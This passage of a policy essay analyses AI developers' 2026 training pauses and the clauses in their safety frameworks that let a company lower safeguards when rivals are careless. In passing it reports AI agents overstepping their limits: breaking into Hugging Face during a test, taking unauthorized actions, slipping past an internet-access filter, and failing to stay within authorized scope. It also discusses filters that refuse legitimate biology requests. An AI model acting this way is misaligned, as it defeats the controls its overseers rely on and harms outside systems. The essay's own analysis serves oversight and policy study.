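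A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, so the filing is better evidence of a delay than an essay by the chief executive. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic delayed something, though outsiders cannot check the dates from the filing. The filing also warns investors that caution might cost them money. This warning may protect future caution, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to complain if Anthropic falls behind for the sake of safety. But it does not commit Anthropic to being cautious.

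Investors did not seem to mind when Amodei publicized the delay on 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of investors' views, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forces some funds to buy. January should be more informative, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. It would then be doing so under the scrutiny of public shareholders and with Google's newer models on the market.

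### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI's pauses began in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

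Anthropic paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic described a narrower pause, which covered the riskier training environments. Anthropic also moved some teams to other work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they had to meet security criteria before returning.

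These pauses probably overlapped, which would have reduced how much ground each company lost to the other. But Anthropic didn't disclose its pause until the end of August, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on it. Meta also appears not to have slowed down, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Press accounts differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

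On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Over the next two months, Google released its Gemini 4 models and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so OpenAI probably lost sales by holding its model back.

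These decisions were costly, but they are weaker evidence of voluntary caution than the Mythos delay. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has good commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Businesses are also less likely to buy a model that exceeds its authority.

Employees and the public were also pressing the companies to slow down. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The companies may have paused partly to reassure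 their staff, a motive that is hard to separate from concern about the risk itself.

### When a written threshold caused the delay

OpenAI delayed Astra for a different reason. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and the next day it announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first. It released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after announcing the pause, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced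 cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's delay of Astra might be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had already kept Mythos off general sale for similar reasons, but OpenAI also restricted its own research.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement may have come before August, so the figures do not show how much the delay contributed. OpenAI also accepted that the new protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

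Of the year's pauses, this one most clearly shows a safety framework working as intended. OpenAI defined the threshold before it had the model, and acted before Astra was known to have caused any harm. The Hugging Face incident had surely made OpenAI more alert, but that incident did not involve Astra. OpenAI did not mention its clause on careless rivals, and would have struggled to use it against Anthropic, which had waited for stronger cyber safeguards before putting its Mythos models on general sale.

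The law had no visible influence on any of these decisions. OpenAI did not cite a legal duty in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, and Amodei presented Anthropic's training delay as voluntary. But California can penalize a company that breaks its own framework, so legal risk may have given OpenAI another reason to follow its rules closely.

### What Amodei promised alone in September

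In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It promised to help build the systems for a credible pause. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because it would apply only if every rival did the same. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

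On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to study and correct their models' behaviour.

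Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first. It promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and report incidents. The Business Times reported that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei expected this to need government support, partly because of competition law. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

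It makes commercial sense for a company to admit evaluators on its own but to make a general slowdown conditional on rivals joining. Evaluators take up staff time and may see trade secrets, but they don't hold up a model, so the company doesn't lose much ground. It would lose far more by slowing down while its rivals did not. Amodei was particularly worried that American companies would greatly restrain themselves, believing China was doing the same, and that China would then break the agreement and gain geopolitical dominance.

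But evaluators could also make the later steps easier. A promise to slow down if others do means little when nobody can check what the others are doing, and Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any such commitment. If several companies admitted them, each would have more reason to believe that its rivals were keeping their commitments.

### How the other companies answered

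Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Earlier that week, he had told staff that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other developers, though some might refuse. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), which cited Bloomberg for the remarks to staff, noted that in 2023 Altman had rejected a widely signed call for a pause.

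On 14 September Altman wrote that American competitive pressure should not justify recklessness, or letting capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) also reports him saying that companies should first do what they can by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 clause, under which OpenAI can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival's weak ones. Altman could reply that the clause does not allow any meaningful increase in overall risk, so using it properly would not be reckless. He also referred only to American competition, which leaves room for an exception if the careless rival is Chinese.

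Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about AI speeding up its own development, Amodei's first concern. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

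Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main dissenter. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. He believes each company should decide for itself when to wait. Meta can still be cautious under this approach, but competitors cannot count on it to join a general slowdown.

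On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but these audits do not slow development that the rules allow. This may be why Meta could sign the accord two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks. The accord could still help with verification, and Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

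Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR published its findings in November. That is quick progress on a promise made in September. However, thezvi finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same access as an employee, because both have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators would be less useful for verifying a slowdown if a company could keep them away from its most commercially sensitive work, where a hidden speed-up would probably show.

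### From 60 days to 14

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. He also described the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily, which were less demanding than those he wanted the law to require.

| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and commercial release, with public reports of serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
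| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed organizations, and a power to block dangerous releases | Has METR assess its models and practices |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Has begun working with evaluators, whose access thezvi considers incomplete |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve its successors | Waits 14 days, with safety work exempt |
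| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | Has put off pretraining by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

The waiting period is the clearest case of Anthropic choosing a weaker rule for itself than the one it wants for everyone. It is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next Fable and Mythos models 48 days later. A 60-day wait could outlast a gap like that, so a model might never work on its immediate successor, while a 14-day wait covers less than a third of the gap.

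Global News attributed the shorter period to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei called it an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions, but only with access to the research.

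A company can ask for a law stricter than its own conduct without being hypocritical. If every American developer had to wait 60 days, none would gain on the others, but a company that waited alone could fall two months behind with each model. Still, Anthropic's choice gives a rough idea of how far behind it is willing to fall by acting alone.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plans differ mainly in that OpenAI would rely on an agreement between developers, and Anthropic on the law. Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a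 company that broke the agreement.

They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI promised to publish its own commercially sensitive figures and did not make this conditional on rivals doing the same. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's numbers.

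Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather give up on superintelligence altogether than build it and have humans lose control over the future. This promise does not depend on what rivals do. Like Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely, it leaves the company to decide whether the condition has been met.

### Whether one company's caution spreads

Amodei defends acting alone with what he calls the "Race to the Top", the idea that a company can adopt a responsible practice and let competition for staff and customers push others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

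This reasoning is the opposite of the one behind a relaxing clause, in which one company's carelessness gives others permission to follow. Altman's pledge on evaluators offers some support for it, since he matched Anthropic's promise almost at once. But that promise was a small commitment compared with delaying a model, and OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face incident. By early December there was no sign that a competitor had copied the more demanding 14-day wait.

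thezvi likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. He also worries that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while it is setting them a good example. Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field.

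### No safeguard lowered in a rival's name

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its promise to pause, partly because competitors might carry on. No other company came as close that year to relaxing its safeguards because of competitors. The rewrite weakened Anthropic's obligations for future models but removed no filter or security measure then in use.

The commercial pressure behind such clauses has been real, at least in biology. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic's filters refuse so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to win customers. Anthropic had spent months trying to make the filters more accurate, but he said it would keep them strict because it had seen worrying results in its trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. If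 his account is accurate, Anthropic knew it was losing business to less restrictive rivals and did not loosen its filters in response. Amodei did not name the rivals or estimate the lost sales, and a more permissive filter isn't necessarily unsafe.

The relaxing clauses went largely untested because, for much of the year, Anthropic's and OpenAI's closest rivals were adding protections or holding models back. Even a company that would readily follow a careless rival could have behaved as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

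A company can also relax its safeguards without invoking a clause. OpenAI and Google can both take rivals into account in safety reviews that they don't have to announce. Companies like to publicize their pauses, but outsiders would seldom learn that a company had decided not to build a filter because its competitors had none.

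## How the clauses differ and whether they make caution credible

The table compares the passages that can allow a rival's conduct to change what a company requires of itself. Meta's framework has no clause about rivals, but under its 2025 text, a rival's model could raise the baseline and so lower the danger rating of Meta's own model.

| Framework | Trigger | Proof required | Who decides | Floor | Disclosure | Way back |
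|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | Public acknowledgement, and information to support the claim of being more protective | None stated |
| Google, version 2.0 | Other organizations do not adopt similar protocols | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
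| Google, version 3.1 | Similar public models have weaker safeguards, or similar models have security no better than Google's | Google's own assessment | An internal governance function | Remaining risk that Google considers acceptable | No duty to mention the comparison | No duty to restore safeguards |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | None stated | Presumably the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None stated | The overall level of risk, including from Anthropic's models | None stated |
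| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | A duty to delay applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards | Clear or strong evidence about competitors | Anthropic, but the board and the Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The plans Anthropic carries out regardless of others | A comparison with competitors, if Anthropic considers the overall risk high and cites them to go ahead | The duty applies again if its conditions return |
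| Meta, 2025 | A rival's model already gives attackers similar help | Meta's own studies, with no fixed number | Senior decision-makers at Meta | Moderate risk, measured against the baseline | None specific to rivals | None stated |

None of these companies has to ask an outsider to confirm that the trigger has occurred, and none has to restore lowered safeguards by a set date. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found that Google's framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". The other frameworks do too, although the veto that Anthropic's Trust has over some Risk Reports is a partial exception.

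OpenAI attaches the most conditions to lowering a safeguard, but the number of conditions is a poor guide to how much protection the public gets unless the ordinary requirements are equally strict. A company needs an exception only if it has promised something demanding. Under Anthropic's current policy, many of the strongest safeguards are only recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic can omit them without lowering any safeguard it has promised. Google can reach a similar result by judging the remaining risk acceptable.

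### Promises that nobody expects a company to keep

The main argument for these clauses is that they are more honest than an unconditional promise. If a company will relax its safety commitments once a careless rival threatens its business, a promise to keep them whatever happens is worth little, and outsiders may rely on it and prepare for the wrong future.

GovAI saw three options for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use the exception that applies when competitors are careless, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the last. It objected to using the exception because that would reward Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. GovAI's argument for honesty also counts against relaxing clauses, because a company that wants to relax its commitments has to produce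 the estimate that allows it.

An exception could still help if it made the company more likely to keep its promise in the cases the exception doesn't cover. Suppose a company faces ten decisions about whether to delay a dangerous model. In six of them its rivals are careful, and in four a rival is careless. The company has promised to delay unconditionally, but its employees consider that unrealistic, so it keeps the promise in 70 percent of the cases where rivals are careful and 20 percent of the cases where one is careless. On average it delays five times out of ten.

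Suppose the company now adds an exception for careless rivals and always uses it. If the exception changes nothing else, the company delays only 4.2 times out of ten, and the public loses some protection. But employees and customers might take the narrower promise more seriously, and the company might no longer be able to excuse breaking it by calling the whole policy impractical. If the company then keeps the promise in 95 percent of the cases with careful rivals, it delays 5.7 times out of ten. The exception leads to more delays than having no exception only if that rate rises above about 83 percent. There is no good evidence on whether exceptions have this effect, because no company is known to have used one.

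An unconditional promise can also influence the company that made it. GovAI accepted that Anthropic's old promise meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more harm to the company's reputation. It thought a real pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have led others to act, whereas a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would not get the same reaction. GovAI was less troubled than others by the loss of the promise, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But even a promise with a 20 percent chance of surviving pressure gives some protection, and a company removes that protection when it replaces the promise with an exception.

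Removing the condition about rivals does not make a promise credible either. Anthropic's delay in November had no such condition, but Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, as Tech Trenches objected. A promise is easier to believe when outsiders can tell whether the company has broken it, and they often can't if the company never specified what it had to do.

### When a condition deters a rival

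A second argument is that a relaxing clause may never take effect, because a careless rival has less to gain from dropping its safeguards if it knows that other companies will follow.

The invented numbers below are a rival's earnings, which depend on what it does and on what one other company does.

| | Other company keeps its safeguards | Other company drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its safeguards | 2 | 0 |
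| Rival drops its safeguards | 3 | 1 |

If the rival believes that the other company will keep its safeguards no matter what, it drops its own, because that earns it 3 instead of 2. If it believes that the other company would respond by dropping its safeguards too, it expects to earn only 1 from dropping its own, so it keeps them and earns 2. The clause then protects both companies' users without either company lowering its safeguards.

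The clause deters the rival only if the rival thinks the other company is more than 50 percent likely to follow it in dropping safeguards. If the rival puts that chance at *p*, it expects to earn 3 − 2*p* by dropping its safeguards, compared with 2 by keeping them. Suppose it thinks the other company has a 60 percent chance of noticing, and a 70 percent chance of following if it notices. The combined chance is 42 percent, so the rival still expects to earn 2.16 by dropping its safeguards. The clause then fails to deter it, and there is a 42 percent chance that both companies end up without safeguards.

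Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes that the person making it will carry it out. The companies' clauses meet neither condition well. OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust" its safeguards and Anthropic that it "might decide" to lower them, but a rival can't infer from these permissions that either company will use them. Google's 2025 condition did not specify what a rival would have to do to trigger it. Google's current rules and Meta's baseline can take effect during a safety review that the rival never hears about, so they can hardly influence the rival beforehand.

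Whether the rival believes the threat also depends on what the other company would gain by following. Suppose that company earns 0 if it stays strict beside a careless rival and 1 if it follows. It has a good reason to follow even without a clause, and a rival that understands this is already deterred. If the company's customers value safety enough that it earns 1.5 by staying strict, following would reduce its earnings, and the rival should doubt that it will follow. The clause is most useful in the narrower case where following would be profitable but the company had promised never to do it, because the rival can no longer rely on that promise to protect its advantage.

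Slow confirmation weakens the deterrent further. Suppose the rival can sell its model for 24 months before a better one replaces it. If the other company needs 6 months to confirm the trigger and then follows at once, the rival earns 3 for 6 months and 1 for the remaining 18, an average of 1.5. That is less than the 2 it would earn by keeping its safeguards. If confirmation takes 15 months, the average is 2.25, and the rival does better by dropping them. The break-even point is half the model's commercial life, and frontier models are replaced quickly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and their leads over one another are shorter still. A careful investigation could easily take longer than a company's lead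 lasts.

The case for a matching clause is stronger under the same earnings. Suppose both companies start without safeguards and earn 1 each. A rival that adds safeguards alone earns 0, so it has no commercial reason to go first. If the other company has credibly promised to match it, the rival expects to earn 2, which gives it a reason. A matching clause also does less harm if it fails. If nobody believes it, safeguards stay where they were, whereas a relaxing clause that fails to deter can leave both companies without safeguards.

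Anthropic's 2026 policy gives rivals little incentive to adopt safeguards first. If one company in the field remains careless, Anthropic promises to match a rival's safeguards only if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

### A company that judges its own rival

The company that wants to relax its safety commitments also judges whether its rival has been careless, and it benefits from deciding that the rival has been. Even an honest company would make mistakes, because it sees little of what its rivals do.

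Suppose 20 percent of rivals with a dangerous model are careless. The company correctly identifies 90 percent of the careless ones but also misjudges 20 percent of the careful ones, for example because they keep some safeguards secret. Out of 100 rivals, it would accuse 18 careless ones and 16 careful ones. Even if it judged honestly, it would be wrong in nearly half of the cases where it relaxed its safeguards. A company with a product to launch would probably misjudge more than 20 percent of the careful ones.

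OpenAI's standard of rigorous confirmation should reduce these errors, if OpenAI applies it strictly. OpenAI also promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Its framework allows employees to request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation on safeguards, and any employee can report a suspected violation. These checks could expose a finding that plainly contradicts the evidence. They would be less useful where the evidence is thin and reasonable people disagree, which is likely when a finding concerns what happens inside another company.

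Even the rival's capability can be hard to establish. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as part of a shared measure, but its chief scientist acknowledged that this measure doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. A rival could therefore appear to be below a threshold on the shared measure but be well above it in practice.

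More information about rivals would not always help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions, while one that doesn't know may be more careful. The model is very simple, but it suggests that companies should share evidence about their safeguards more readily than evidence about how far ahead they are. Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead requires evidence about how far ahead it is.

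### How three companies can all end up lower

The relative minimum in OpenAI's clause does more damage when several companies use the same rule.

Suppose companies A, B and C each receive 100 dangerous requests. A blocks 99, B 90 and C 80. C then removes most of its filters and blocks only 30. B relaxes in response but stays more protective than C, blocking 35. A's rival B no longer has comparable safeguards, so A drops to 40.

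| | At the start | C drops | B follows | A follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 99 | 99 | 99 | 40 |
| B blocks | 90 | 90 | 35 | 35 |
| C blocks | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Requests answered, out of 300 | 31 | 81 | 136 | 195 |

The companies remain in the same order, and A and B can both truthfully claim to be more protective than the rival they followed. But the number of dangerous requests that get an answer has risen from 31 to 195. C's carelessness accounts for 50 of the additional answers, and A and B, by following, account for the other 114.

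OpenAI's other main condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, should stop this. On these numbers B adds 55 answers and A adds 59, so neither could honestly claim to meet it. They could reply that the people they used to block would have gone to C anyway, but that is only partly true here. If an attacker tries each company once and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is 29 percent at the start, 73 percent after C drops its filters, and 96 percent after B and A follow. C causes most of the increase, but B and A still let through most of the attackers who would otherwise have failed at all three companies.

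The retreats could also add up unnoticed, as in risk creep, if B and A each measured only the change in risk from its own decision. A condition on overall risk is much stronger if it applies to the whole increase since the first retreat.

Defenders of the clause can fairly reply that this example assumes A and B want to relax their protections. The clause allows this but doesn't require it, and in 2026 the leading companies mostly added protections when their rivals did. The process could also reverse. If C restored its filters to 80, B would have to move above 80 and A above B, provided the promise to stay more protective still applied. Anthropic's 2024 exception had no such rule, so companies that used it could have kept their weaker protections after C restored its own.

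### When the added risk really is small

OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that a company adds little risk when a rival is careless. Whether this is true depends on how the danger from one model relates to the danger from another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 0.5 percent chance with them. A company with safeguards has one rival, which has none. If the two models' risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.96 × 0.995), or about 4.5 percent. If the company drops its safeguards too, the chance rises to 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or about 7.8 percent. The company's contribution is substantial, since it raises the total risk by about three quarters.

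The result is different if all the danger comes from attackers who would get the same help from the rival if the company turned them away. The total is then about 4 percent whatever the company does, because the same people attempt the same attacks. Most real cases probably lie in between.

| Share of the danger that the rival's model already causes | Total if the company keeps its safeguards | Total if it drops them | Increase |
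|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.8% | 3.4 points |
| Three quarters | 4.1% | 5.0% | 0.8 points |
| All | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |

A company that relies on this argument therefore needs evidence about substitution, not just evidence that its rival is careless. Good evidence would show that the rival's model is as capable as the company's own, that attackers can easily get it, and that they would know to look for it. Even an overlap of three quarters leaves an increase of 0.8 percentage points, which would be intolerable for a disaster that could kill thousands of people.

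If the dangers are independent, the argument gets only slightly stronger as more rivals become careless. If four rivals had already dropped their safeguards, a fifth company that did the same would still add 3.0 percentage points to the total risk. If all five dropped theirs one after another, the total would rise from 2.5 percent to 18.5 percent. Each company could point to the growing danger from the others, but its own contribution would shrink only slightly.

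The argument fits some kinds of misuse, such as a chemist's request for help with a known poison, better than it fits a company's loss of control of its own system. Two companies' systems have different weaknesses, and either system can fail while the other works as intended.

Two models trained in similar ways might share a hidden flaw and so tend to fail together. Dropping the safeguards on the second model would then add less to the chance of at least one disaster. It would still raise the expected number of disasters, from 0.045 to 0.08 in this example, whether or not the failures are related. A disaster would be somewhat less likely than if the models were independent, but two at once would be more likely.

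OpenAI's framework separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second set includes limits on internet access, human approval of an AI agent's actions and records that the agent cannot edit. A narrower clause could use this distinction to allow adjustments only to safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI's clause has no such limit, and it covers AI self-improvement and cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. Google is more careful here, since it compares its models with others mainly in cases of misuse and theft.

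We can also use these numbers to calculate how well deterrence would have to work. With safeguards at both companies, the chance of a disaster is about 1 percent. If the company promises to keep its safeguards, and we assume the rival would then certainly drop its own, the chance is 4.5 percent. With a relaxing clause, both companies drop their safeguards if deterrence fails, and the chance is 7.8 percent. The clause therefore makes the world safer only if it reduces the chance that the rival drops its safeguards to about 51 percent or less. That is possible, but a clause can't deter a rival that has never noticed it.

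### Drafting a better clause

A company that wants a relaxing clause could write a much safer one than those in the table. It might read as follows:

> If an independent evaluator confirms that a rival has released a model with the same dangerous capability and without comparable filters, the company may relax its own filters for 90 days. The relaxed filters must still block at least 85% of the dangerous requests in the evaluator's test. The company must publish the finding before relaxing its filters, and may extend the period only on a new finding. If the evaluator confirms that a rival has better filters, the company must match them within 90 days.

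This draft has four features that the present clauses mostly lack: outside confirmation, a fixed floor, an expiry date and a matching clause.

Outside confirmation would mainly reduce false accusations. In the earlier example, the company misjudged 20 percent of careful rivals and was wrong in nearly half of the cases where it relaxed. If an evaluator cut that error rate to 5 percent, the company would be right in about 82 percent of the cases where it relaxed. It would also have a finding that rivals, regulators and its own employees could take seriously.

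OpenAI already promises outside testing of its models and safeguards when it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. It could ask those testers to examine the trigger as well. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that no well-established organizations exist for broader outside review, and responds that a company could help create them by committing to work with them. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic suggests that the work is possible at a company that cooperates. If a careless rival refused, the evaluator could test only the rival's public product, so the company would have to keep its own security unchanged. That restriction seems right, because nobody should weaken the protection of a dangerous model based on a guess.

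An evaluator could also decide what "more protective" means. One critic of OpenAI's 2025 wording worried that two companies might each accuse the other of recklessness. He suggested requiring a company to match all of its rival's protections and add more, with a trusted outsider comparing the two. Two companies could not both pass that test. He also wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain exactly what it had done wrong, which would make a false accusation riskier.

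A fixed floor would stop safeguards from falling as far as the worst competitor's. If A and B had both promised to block at least 85 dangerous requests, B could have dropped only from 90 to 85, and A to 86. The three companies together would have answered 99 requests instead of 195. OpenAI could add such a floor without a new kind of rule, because its framework already requires it to choose a measure and a performance threshold for each safeguard it prepares for a release. It could publish some of these thresholds as minimums that hold regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing weapons protections is already a modest floor of this kind.

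A floor based on test results can become outdated. Filters that block 85 of 100 requests this year may block far fewer after attackers find a new technique, so the evaluator would have to keep updating the test. The company would also have an incentive to set the floor low, and a floor of 10 in 100 would be little better than none. If the floor is published, critics can at least point out that it is too low before the clause takes effect.

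Putting an expiry date on each adjustment limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose that in each quarter there is a 5 percent chance that a company wrongly concludes a careful rival has become careless. Over three years, the chance of at least one such error is about 46 percent. If the clause has no process for restoring safeguards, a single error can lower them permanently. If every adjustment ends after 90 days, these errors would leave the company's safeguards relaxed about 5 percent of the time.

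Economists found a similar problem in cartels, which also depend on firms holding back. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see how much their rivals produce and have to infer it from the market price. The firms punish a low price by expanding their own output, even though the price fell by chance and nobody cheated. After a fixed period, they return to restraint. AI companies with similarly poor evidence about each other should also expect to react to carelessness that never happened, so they need a rule for returning to their original safeguards.

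A clause with an expiry date should cover only changes that the company can reverse, which rules out publishing a model's weights. Renewal should also require new evidence, because otherwise the company could extend an adjustment indefinitely by repeating the same finding.

A paired matching clause would let a developer's safeguards rise to match better rivals as well as fall to match worse ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives some idea of the possible gain. It scored developers' published frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, in 780 separate judgements. The median developer scored 18 percent, and could have reached 54 percent by copying the highest-scoring framework on each criterion.

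Copying has limits, because by the same figures even the combined framework would miss nearly half of the standard. The scores also measure written frameworks, and a company could improve its text without changing its safeguards. A matching clause would have to cover the safeguards a company actually uses, which are harder to compare. GovAI encouraged other companies to promise, as Anthropic did, to adopt competitors' safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. That would be a useful start, and companies could go further by accepting somewhat higher costs when the danger is severe.

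Such a clause should require the same standard of proof for relaxing safeguards as for strengthening them. If a company can relax its safeguards after a plausible news report but has to strengthen them only when it has strong evidence, they will weaken over time even if rivals are careful as often as they are careless. Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads has a version of this problem, since starting the duty takes more evidence than ending it.

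Better drafting would not help if the company could rewrite its framework instead of using the clause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A company that wants others to rely on its clause should protect it from quick amendment, for example by publishing any weaker version 90 days before it takes effect and asking the same evaluator to assess it. Rivals would then have time to respond, and employees and regulators would have time to object, before the safeguards changed.
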